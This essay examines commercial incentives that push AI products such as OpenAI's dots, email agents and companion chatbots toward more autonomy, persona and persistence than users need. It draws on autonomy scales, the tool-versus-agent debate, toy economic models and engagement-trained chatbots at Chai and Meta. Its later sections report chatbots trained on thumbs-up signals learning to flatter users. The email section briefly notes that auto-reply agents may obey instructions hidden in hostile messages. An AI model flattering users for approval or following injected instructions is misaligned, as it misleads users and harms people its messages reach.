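# Commercial incentives that push AI products toward more agency than users need

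## What it means for a product to have more agency than its users need

AI products differ in how much they do on their own. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops. An AI agent, which connects a language model to software tools such as a browser or an email account, can work through a task of many steps while its user does something else. Products also differ in whether they present a character with a name and a manner, remember their users, and contact them first. Companies add these features because people find them useful, but they may also do so to keep people using the product, charge them more, or set the product apart from a rival's. Both motives can lead to the same design, so it is hard to tell from the outside which one explains it.

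Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, have all of these properties. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after the user has left, and appears as a fuzzy coloured character that the user can name. It also asks for approval before sensitive actions. To judge whether a product like this does more than its users need, one has to consider each property separately.

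### Agency and autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes between "agency" and "autonomy", which many writers use interchangeably. Agency is what a system can do in the world, meaning the tools, data and actions available to it. (The paper defines it more philosophically, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but applies the definition by looking at tools.) Autonomy is the extent to which a system is designed to operate without the user's involvement. A program that can only call a calculator has very little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background, doing large volumes of sums that nobody looks at. An agent with many tools that stops to consult its user has more agency than the calculator program but less autonomy.

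On this view, autonomy is a design decision. A company can adopt a better model without making its product less supervised, and a buyer can write a limit on autonomy into a contract. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prefer a single scale, which runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a model that writes and runs new code. They find that risks to people grow along the scale, and they see no clear benefit at the top. That may be the right scale for safety, but it is too coarse for judging whether a product fits its users, since a company can cut a product's autonomy and its tools separately.

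Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. In their running example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level.

At Level 1, the user is an operator. The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. It takes no action until the user invokes it or approves a suggestion. Feng and colleagues think this suits work where the stakes and the expertise are both high.

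At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over any part of the agent's work at any time. People who want to learn or keep a skill may prefer this even when the agent could do all the work.

At level 3, the user becomes a consultant. The agent now leads, works for longer stretches, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can request changes but may not be able to edit the work directly.

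A level 4 agent involves its user only as an approver. It contacts the user when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. In the example, it picks a format for the report and asks for a yes or no, whereas a level 3 agent would have asked what the user wanted from the report. This works well for many small decisions where errors do little harm. The danger is rubber-stamping, because people who have stopped following the work approve things less carefully.

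At Level 5, the user is an observer who can only read an activity log and use an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for sealed test environments and for material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and traces them to two scales older than language models, a ten-step scale for remotely operating undersea equipment and the SAE levels of driving automation. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes other scales, which grade an agent's success at tasks or the agent's own role. One advantage of grading by the user's role is that people can compare what a product leaves them to do with what they wanted to do themselves.

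Few products operate at a single level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The main chat assistants ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, staff set up an agent at level 1 or 2, but once live it often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. A single chat product could cover most of the range, with ordinary conversation at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at level 3 or above. Staufer and colleagues point out that someone typing into a familiar box may therefore not foresee which request will set off actions with real consequences.

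### Persona and persistence

Persona is a consistent human-like character that a product presents, with a name, a tone or apparent feelings. Persistence is a product's ability to continue across sessions, through memory, background activity or messages it sends unprompted. Neither depends on the other, or on autonomy. A companion chatbot can have a vivid character and a long memory but no tools, while a script that files invoices every night persists without any character. Mitchell and colleagues list personification, personalisation and proactivity as separate functions, and they note that even the simplest systems on their scale can be uncannily human-like. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied two of these properties separately, by turning a model's warmth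 up or down and by giving or withholding its record of earlier chats.

When a product combines access to a user's data, freedom to act and a character, it is easy to misjudge what each contributes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tested a dot, a blue cloud named Kicker, it declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. These tasks required access to his messages and calendar and some freedom to act, but not a named character. The character may still have made the product more pleasant to use, which has some value.

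### One email assistant, step by step

Email shows the whole range well, because companies already sell nearly every step of it.

At the lowest level of agency, a product suggests a phrase or short reply. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, from January 2026, describes one-click Suggested Replies, which the user can refine and then approve. A good suggestion saves a little typing, and a bad one takes only a moment to read and ignore.

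At the next level, Gmail's Help Me Write tool drafts a whole email from a short instruction. This saves more time but requires more access, because the system analyses the user's past emails to match their style (Fortune, 2026). The user still sends every message, so the tool has hardly any more autonomy. But a tired user can miss a wrong date or a rash promise in a fluent draft.

Having AI agents sort an inbox is a bigger change than it looks. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes using several agents to summarise his mail each morning and flag what he must answer. He had probably been spending more time managing email than replying to it, so the gain is large. The agents don't need to be able to send anything, which keeps their agency low, but they work unsupervised and determine what he sees. If they leave out an important message, nothing on the screen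 shows that it is missing.

Claude, Anthropic's model, gained the ability to send email in Gmail in August 2026. *How to let Claude send emails for you* (Vătu, 2026) explains that it can also read, label, archive, sort and forward messages, and that the user can require approval before it acts. Agency and autonomy are thus separate settings in the same product. According to Anthropic, Claude by default asks before sending each message unless the user has turned on Auto mode, and the owners of business accounts decide whether staff may let it send without asking each time. This saves the user some copying and clicking, but a mistake can now reach other people, and the only safeguard is an approval that the user may give without reading the message.

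At the highest level of agency, the assistant answers mail by itself. Google Workspace Marketplace lists an add-on called Mail Agent that replies automatically to customers, colleagues and sales enquiries, or drafts replies for the owner to approve. Its slogan describes an inbox that is "Fully staffed. 24/7." Automatic replies spare people an overnight wait, but nobody checks them first, so an invented refund policy goes straight to the customer, and the system may carry out instructions hidden in a hostile message. Some of this risk falls on people who did not choose to use the product. For 21 of the 30 products they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

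Going from the fourth step to the fifth saves the user only the reading and a click. That is very little for someone with six letters a day, but it is most of the work for a shop with four hundred questions about late parcels.

### When agency is excess

A product has excess agency when it has autonomy, persona or persistence beyond what the user's purpose requires, and a simpler design would serve that purpose as well at lower cost or risk. This uses "agency" a little loosely, since in the strict sense the word concerns what a system can reach. The security rule of least privilege addresses surplus access by giving a system only the access its task requires. A minimal-agency design applies the same limit to autonomy, persona and persistence.

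The test is whether a simpler version would have met the same purpose as well. The answer can differ between two people with the same product, and even between two features for one person. Siegler relies on his agents to sort his mail but rejects every reply they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. A version that only sorted mail would serve him as well, whereas the parcel shop might well need the drafting and not the sorting.

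The comparison also has to count the burden of supervision. Supervision takes time, and Siegler finds reviewing the drafts tedious in itself. A cautious design that requires an hour of checking serves the purpose less well than one that requires none, unless the checking catches errors that justify the hour.

Feng and colleagues propose a procedure that comes close to measuring excess agency. An evaluator would first run an agent alone on a set of tasks. If it missed a chosen success rate, a person would give approvals, then advice, then more active help until it passed. This would show the least human involvement the agent needs. An evaluator looking for excess would instead start with the simplest version and add autonomy only until the product does its job. An agent that passes alone at level 5 still has more autonomy than the user needs if a level 2 version would pass with less risk and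 no more trouble. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because the simpler version may not exist, or may exist only inside the company.

### Need, want and use

Without a direct comparison, people argue from what users say they want or from what users do. Both can mislead.

When Claude became able to send email, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* collected reactions from X. One user predicted that the hard part would be the apology email afterwards, and another feared that Claude would reveal the user's costs to a client. These fears are reasonable, but they come from people who chose to post, and much of the alarm was about Claude sending email without permission, which it did not do by default. What people want also changes with experience. Siegler at first still checked his inbox himself, but a few months later he was content to leave it to the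 agents. Even a careful survey, such as one that asks workers to rate on a five-level scale how much human involvement they want in each task, records only what they think at one moment.

Observed use is the best evidence for the view that products become more agentic because people like them that way. But even when people keep choosing the agent over the plain version, their reasons can be unclear. Google's internal data, which Fortune reported, showed that 70% of the business users of Help Me Write took the suggestion. The figure leaves out everyone who never opened the tool, and it cannot show whether a shorter suggestion would have done as well. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but they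 also interrupt it more often, so a count of approvals alone would wrongly suggest that they had stopped supervising.

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows a wider gap between use and benefit. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warm versions about 7 points more engaging than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The difference in how engaging they found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Memory of earlier chats made no difference to the ratings. People with the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future,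 yet four weeks of use brought no discernible gain in their psychosocial health. A company that tracked only users' wish to come back would have counted the warm persona as a success. However, these were short, assigned conversations, and people who seek out such a product may get more from it.

Somebody has to judge what users need, and that judgment can be wrong, so need is a less reliable standard than it might seem. A designer who decides that nobody needs a friendly voice may have misunderstood what some users came for. What users need, want and use are all evidence about how a product compares with a simpler design, but none of them can replace that comparison.

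### How companies measure use and earn money

Companies can measure use far more easily than need, and most of the terms they work with describe use. Engagement is how much people use a product, in messages, minutes or active days. Anthropic puts the average for Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user, which could mean that the tool is indispensable or that it is slow. Retention is the share of users who still use the product after a set time. If 1,000 people sign up and 300 still use it a month later, its 30-day retention is 30%.

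A company can measure a feature's effect on such numbers with an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. Because users are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the design. The test is therefore very good at showing that a feature causes people to stay longer, but the company needs a separate measurement to learn whether staying longer benefited them, and it may not take one.

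How much a company cares about these numbers depends on how it charges. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so the company relies on renewals, and a heavy user brings in no more than a light one but costs more to serve. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered dots only to Pro subscribers, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave dots' heavy use of computing power as a reason. In December 2026, after efficiency improvements, the company added them to the Plus plan at no extra cost.

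Advertising lets a company offer the product to users for free. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so the company's income grows with the number of users and the time they spend on the product.

Usage-based pricing charges by the amount of computation or the number of actions, so longer runs bring in more revenue, at least until customers notice the cost. Some products, such as Meta's free agent, Muse, don't fit neatly into any of these models. Newsroom America reports that Meta plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions, which would tie the company's income from the agent to how much people buy through it.

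## Why a firm may profit from more agency than its users want

There are two main explanations for why AI products keep gaining agency. One is that agents are more useful than the tools they replace, so the companies that build them win customers. The other is that a company gains from extra autonomy, persona or persistence in ways its users do not, such as through a usage fee, a sale to an advertiser or another month's subscription. Both can be true of the same product, but they differ on whether a simpler version would have served its users better.

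### The debate over tools and agents

The first explanation comes from an argument about safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, would not recommend donating to the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to assume a very capable AI would have to be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

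Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then presents the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He reasoned that programmers can leave out the execution step because nearly all software keeps it separate from the calculation. He therefore thought the tool should be our "default picture" of advanced AI, and that it could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

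He had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that security measures should stop them. That may be the right policy, but it doesn't explain why ordinary companies would keep selling tools if their customers preferred agents.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs limited to giving advice will tend to lose out to AIs that act, partly for economic reasons. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process has a limited effect because the other steps still take time. If a person who oversees a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. As the AI gets faster, the person takes up a larger share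 of the remaining time, so removing them speeds up the process by a larger factor. Human errors can also matter more as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People also want outcomes more than advice, just as a driver wants to reach a destination more than to receive good directions.

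Gwern's second reason is that agency can make a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to consult a database will learn more efficiently than one that passively receives its inputs. An agent can also choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

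That last argument is about what a system can do, but a product's behavior also depends on the defaults the company chooses. An agent that could stay quiet may still send a notification because the company counts daily visits. The economic argument is also stronger for users such as the parcel shop than for people who get little mail. Gwern expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure towards them would persist.

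So far, events have mostly supported Gwern's view. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's post, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI. But the commenter thought Gwern was winning in the end, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Products like OpenAI's dots have since gone further in that direction. Yet Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution can stay separate. Depending on a setting, Claude can draft an email and wait for approval or send it without asking.

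Drexler (2019) was more doubtful than Gwern that markets strongly reward agency. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he called the practical incentives to build general, self-improving agents "surprisingly weak". He argued that customers value services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every competence. Developers who optimise a system for a bounded task will also tend to remove whatever the task doesn't use. Drexler accepted agents that do a defined job, which he counted as services. He also allowed for a seamless interface that coordinates many services, which could look much like an all-purpose assistant from the outside. His argument is therefore more about how companies will build such assistants than whether they will sell them.

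The way early chatbots were trained also gives a reason to doubt Gwern's claim about intelligence. Most of the computing went into training models to predict fixed collections of text, and fairly little further training made them able to hold a conversation. This suggests that the intelligence comes mainly from a core that is not an agent, and that agents are one specialised use of it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, has since become a larger part of training, which strengthens Gwern's claim about intelligence, but the economic claim holds in either case.

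In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) expected demand to settle at a moderate level of agency. Buyers want to give a system an objective and have it plan how to meet it, but they don't want it to use every available means. Grace observed that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. This may be partly because employers lack trust in their staff, since they give more freedom to people who have proved themselves. Buyers could come to treat AI agents the same way.

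Grace added that even this middling level is probably more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, such as the customer who receives an invented refund policy. That is a different problem from excess agency, since the shop that sent the reply may have had exactly the product it needed.

This debate mostly assumes that a company makes money by giving buyers what they want. Drexler noted an exception, warning of seductive services that harm people who welcome them. He said AI was already being used to make games more addictive and to build comfortable filter bubbles.

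### A model of the firm's choice

A small model illustrates how a firm's interests can lead it to choose a different design from the one that suits users best. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real product.

Let *a* be how agentic a product is, on a scale from 0 to 10 that combines autonomy, persona and persistence, and let the product's value to its users be 10*a* − *a*². The benefit, 10*a*, grows by the same amount with each unit of *a*, while the burden of supervision, mistakes and unwanted attention, *a*², grows by more with each unit. Value peaks at *a* = 5, where it is 50 − 25 = 25.

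Now suppose that the firm earns half of this value, because satisfied users pay more and stay longer. It also earns 2 for every unit of *a*, from usage fees, advertising or commissions. Its income is then

½(10*a* − *a*²) + 2*a* = 7*a* − ½*a*²

which peaks at *a* = 7. User value there is 70 − 49 = 21. Compared with *a* = 5, the firm's income rises from 22.5 to 24.5, so users lose 4 in order for the firm to gain 2.

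The firm overshoots even though it has a stake in pleasing its users, because near the top of the curve a little too much agency lowers their value only slightly. Going from 5 to 6 reduces it by 1. The firm bears half of that loss and gains 2 in side income. Almost any side income will therefore push a firm at least slightly past what is best for users. Users may not notice, since the value of 21 they get at the firm's chosen level is still far better than having no product, and it equals what they would get at *a* = 3, from a product that did too little.

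Computing costs can reverse the bias. If each unit of agency costs the firm 3 to run, its income becomes 4*a* − ½*a*², and it chooses *a* = 4. User value is then 24, and users would prefer more agency. The effect is strongest for firms that charge a flat fee or nothing. Character.AI, a companion app with many free users, pays for the computing behind every reply, and OpenAI cited dots' heavy use of computing when it limited them to its Pro plan. The effect weakens as computing gets cheaper. At a cost of 2 per unit the firm chooses 5, which is the users' optimum, and at a cost of 1 it chooses 6.

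The result also depends on how much the firm loses when its users are worse off. If they pay a flat fee and cannot easily leave, it may lose very little. With computing costs again ignored, a firm that earns only a quarter of user value chooses *a* = 9, and user value falls to 9. But lock-in does not always lead to more agency. With computing costs included, the same firm chooses *a* = 3, because its customers will also put up with a product that does too little.

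| Case | Firm's share of user value | Side income per unit | Computing cost per unit | Firm's choice of *a* | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side income | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Side income | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Side income and computing cost | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Locked-in users | 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Locked-in users and computing cost | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 21 |

All five rows follow from one formula. If *s* is the firm's share of user value, *m* its side income per unit and *c* its computing cost per unit, the firm chooses *a* = 5 + (*m* − *c*)/(2*s*).

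Agency has several parts, and a firm may have reason to provide more of one and less of another. Long unsupervised runs use a lot of computing, while a name and a friendly tone use almost none. A firm that is short of computing might therefore give its users too little autonomy and too much persona in the same product.

The model also leaves out competitors. If a rival offered *a* = 5 and users could see that it suited them better, they would switch, and the first firm would have to match it. How well competition protects users therefore depends on whether they can judge a product before they commit to it.

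### Buyers who overrate features

In 2005, Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, then at the University of Maryland, published experiments suggesting that buyers often judge products badly, choosing the one that does the most and then finding it tiresome to use. They called this problem "feature fatigue". CBS News' *Feature Fatigue Hits Gadget Users* describes three studies in which undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190, assessed digital audio and video players with varying numbers of features.

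According to AcaWiki's summary of *Feature Fatigue*, the first two studies looked at choices people made before using a product. In one, participants expected models with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and still tended to choose them, whether or not they were experts. In the other, participants picked the features for their own player. Most chose many, although they also expected more features to make the player harder to use. People therefore knew about the drawback but gave it too little weight.

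The third study compared ratings before and after use. Once participants had tried a player, ease of use mattered more to them and capability mattered less. Overall, 66% preferred the model with the most features before use, but 56% preferred a simpler one after using the product, though a sizeable minority did not, according to a press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006).

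Thompson and her co-authors also modelled the company's decision and found that the number of features that wins the most first-time buyers is too high, because disappointed customers are less likely to come back. The more a company depends on future sales, the fewer features it should include. The illustrative model gives the same result if shoppers believe that each unit of agency brings them 14 when it really brings 10. The value they expect is then 14*a* − *a*², which peaks at *a* = 7. A firm that sells on first impressions will build that product even without side income, and its users will get a value of 21 instead of the 25 they could have had.

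Mercedes-Benz once had to undo this kind of excess by removing more than 600 electronic functions from its cars, according to CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, a summary of the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*. One irritating feature stored the driver's preferred seat position in the car key. Drivers who borrowed their spouse's key got the spouse's seat position and could not restore their own. This was a small problem of persistence, because the system kept a setting that the current driver did not want.

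In a later study, however, described in AcaWiki's *The Social Utility of Feature Creep*, people thought better of consumers who chose feature-rich products, so a buyer may gain something even from unused features. Miller (2015) found in a doctoral dissertation, *Less Is More, Until It Isn’t*, that the effect reversed when people bought experiences. A companion chatbot may be closer to an experience than to a video player.

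It is also unclear how far these findings apply to agents. McCombs School of Business' *Marketers Can Manage 'Feature Creep'* reports an experiment in which people rated a smart home system's usability at 3.56 when its many features were unlike one another and at 4.13 when they were very similar. An agent can hide connections to thousands of apps behind a single text box, so it may not look as hard to use as that result would suggest. The user then has to check the agent's work and guess what a request will set off. Shoppers are even less likely to foresee that difficulty than the difficulty of using a crowded remote control.

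However, most people buy a video player once, while an AI subscription comes up for renewal every month. The company therefore has a reason to care whether customers are satisfied after using the product, and customers can correct a bad choice by cancelling. This correction works less well when an employer picks the product and someone else has to use it.

### When people use more than they want

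Experience does not always correct the mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, may make things worse, because the guest may have been hoping someone would move it. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely infer that the guest loved it.

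Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a considered self, which looks ahead. In the model, the considered self's preferences are the user's real ones. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, and if it does, the user continues automatically. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the content's "moreishness". The considered self is still interested after each item with probability *q*. While its interest lasts, an item is worth *v* on average, and *W* is what the user could have gained by doing something else.

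A session then has two phases. In the first, the considered self gains *v* − *W* per item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. In the second it has had enough but cannot leave until the impulsive self lets go, and it loses *W* on each further item. Adding the phases together gives two formulas:

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

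If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away altogether.

The two can diverge, for example, when *W* = 1, *v* = 1.4 and *q* = 0.8. With no moreishness, a session averages 5 items and the user gains 2. If *p* rises to one half, the session grows to 6 items and the gain falls to 1. At two thirds, the session reaches 7 items and the user gains nothing. If *p* goes any higher, the user quits and session length drops to zero, so the company sees steady growth until people suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

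The company could also lengthen sessions by offering content that stays interesting for longer. If *p* is zero and *q* rises from 0.8 to 6/7, a session again averages 7 items, but the user now gains 2.8. An A/B test that recorded only session length would show the same increase for both changes.

In another of the model's examples, content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, so users benefit from some increase in moreishness before further increases make them worse off. A tutoring chatbot's lively manner, for example, might hold a student's attention through a useful exercise and then through twenty minutes of unhelpful chat.

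The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly treats what they do as proof of what they want. A firm can therefore build excess agency even without side income, and changing how it earns money would not by itself fix the problem.

The theory fits a chatbot that ends each answer with a tempting offer to continue, which is quite like a feed of videos, so it suits persona and some kinds of persistence. It explains much less about an agent that runs overnight, which gives the user's impulsive self nothing to respond to. It also leaves out habit, because it assumes that past use does not change what the user wants later.

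In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to the warm persona felt about 2.5 points more positive in the moment than those who talked to the cold versions. This effect was small and faded over repeated sessions, and the warm persona brought no lasting benefit. Conversations with AI can therefore please people in the moment without bringing them lasting benefit. Because the researchers assigned the sessions, the experiment cannot show whether a warm persona makes people talk for longer than they want to.

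### Telling the explanations apart

We can't tell which explanation is right from rising agency alone. Suppose better AI raises the benefit of each unit of agency from 10 to 14. The level of agency that is best for users then rises from 5 to 7, and a firm with no side income raises its product to that level. An outside observer who sees only the increase can't distinguish this firm from one that is chasing usage fees or selling to shoppers who overrate features.

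Both explanations can also hold at once. After the same improvement, a firm with a side income of 2 per unit would choose *a* = 9, which gives users a value of 45. Users would prefer this to the old product, which gave them at most 25, but they would get 49 from a version at *a* = 7. A preference for this year's agent over last year's chatbot therefore doesn't rule out excess agency. A fair test would compare the agent with a simpler product built on the same model.

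A good experiment would give people both versions for long enough that the novelty wore off. It would record what they got done, how much time they spent supervising, what went wrong and which version they wanted to keep at the end. If experienced users did better with the more agentic version and chose it, that would support the first explanation. If that version only produced longer sessions or more billable actions, the second would look more likely. Surveys of how much autonomy workers want can suggest where to look for the level of agency that suits users best.

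Outsiders can rarely run an experiment to separate users' needs from a company's incentives, but they can watch what happens when the company changes how it charges. Suppose it moves the same customers from a flat fee to usage-based pricing without changing the underlying model. The customers' needs are the same, so longer default runs after the switch would point to the company's incentives. A fall in computing costs is harder to interpret because it makes more agency worth offering under either explanation, though only the company's incentives would take the product past the point where users stop gaining.

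A product's settings are weaker evidence. A company that believes users want a feature loses little by making it easy to turn off. If the setting is hard to find, or the feature turns back on after an update, there is reason to suspect that the company doubts users want it, though bad design could also be the cause.

The most direct evidence is what a company did when its own measures showed that a feature raised use without helping users. If it dropped the feature, side income did not determine its decision. If it released the feature anyway, that is strong evidence for the second explanation. A company that never measured the benefit may have made the honest mistake that Kleinberg and his co-authors describe, although it may also have had little interest in finding out.

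## How engagement data are used to train chatbots

A company can train a chatbot on records of what users did, so that it gives more of the kinds of reply that kept people talking, without having to work out which features keep people using it. The company logs conversations and turns users' behaviour into labels, such as 1 for a reply that the user answered and 0 for one that the user didn't. It then trains a reward model to predict the label that a new reply would get. The company uses these predictions to choose between possible replies or to train the chatbot, and runs an A/B test to see whether people use the new version more than the old one. If they do, the company releases the new version and repeats the process with the conversations people have with it.

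Training on engagement data can make a chatbot flattering or clinging even if no one involved wants that. If people answer warm replies more often than plain ones, warm replies will get better labels, and the product may acquire more of a persona with each round of training. The result depends heavily on which user behaviour the company counts.

### Chai's labels

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early version of the loop on that app. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a fairly small language model, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. They judged it mainly by mean conversation length:

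MCL(*D*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ |*C*|

Here |*D*| is the number of conversations, and |*C*| is the number of exchanges in one conversation, where an exchange is a user's message and the reply. The sum runs over all the conversations, so three conversations of 2, 5 and 11 exchanges have a mean length of 6.

Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so Chai took its labels from users' behavior. Suppose someone plays a detective game with a character and gets five replies. The first four contain clues, and the player answers each one. The fifth names the murderer, and the player closes the app.

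| Reply | Did the user answer? | Label if one further message is enough (*K* = 1) | Label if it takes two (*K* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 0 | 0 |

*K* is the number of messages the user must send after a reply for it to count as engaging. If someone playing a detective game leaves after a reply solves the case, that reply gets a 0, though it may be the one the player most wanted. A player who left to catch a bus would produce the same labels. Over millions of conversations, interruptions like that affect good and bad replies alike, but users regularly leave after a satisfying ending. A reward model trained on these labels will therefore tend to score another clue above the solution.

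Chai's reward model estimated the probability that a reply would get a 1, given the conversation so far. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-*N* sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged. Choosing from sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% but took about four times as much computing. Chai stayed with four, partly because slower replies discouraged users. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

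Each tenfold increase in the logs used to train the reward model added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the model's size added 5. An app that already has many users therefore has an advantage over a new rival, even if both can buy the same computers.

Irvine and colleagues report gains of up to 70% in mean conversation length and more than 30% in 30-day retention. These are relative gains, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have remained, about 130 now would. The two figures come from different tests, and larger gains in conversation length did not always come with larger gains in retention. In the retention test, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer but raised retention by only 12.1%. Another model predicted whether the user would press the button to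 regenerate a reply. Using it to choose replies that users were unlikely to regenerate made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. A model that predicted both events raised retention the most, by 30.3%, and made conversations 16.8% longer.

In Chai's tests, the replies that prolonged conversations most differed from those that brought the most users back. Avoiding bad replies did more for retention, which fits the view that a company can do well by giving users what they want. But testing retention took thirty days and at least 10,000 new users in each group, while Chai could usually test conversation length in twelve hours. A company in a hurry will be tempted to base most of its decisions on conversation length.

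### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta has since used this training loop on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from Llama 3.1, its general-purpose model, and built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

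Each round begins with logged conversations. Filters remove private, unsafe and near-duplicate material. No single character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter. Trained annotators then read pairs of replies to the same message and choose the more engaging one. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some of the poor replies.

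The main reward model learns from these choices. For a conversation *x*, a chosen reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, training minimises

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where *r* is the score the model gives a reply and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that an annotator would choose the first reply. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss is only 0.13, but if it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of the kinds of reply that annotators choose. Truth and benefit to the user affect the score only if annotators take them into account.

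Other models predict what users will do. One estimates how likely the user is to continue the conversation within ten minutes, which is Chai's first label with a time limit added. Others predict hearts, thumbs up or down, and written feedback. Meta treated all these signals as auxiliary because Nie and colleagues found them too easy to exploit. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups learns to flatter, as also happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users also tend to reward the final answer and ignore the clarifying question that made it possible, so training on their feedback favours long answers over useful questions. Meta ultimately used only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate replies.

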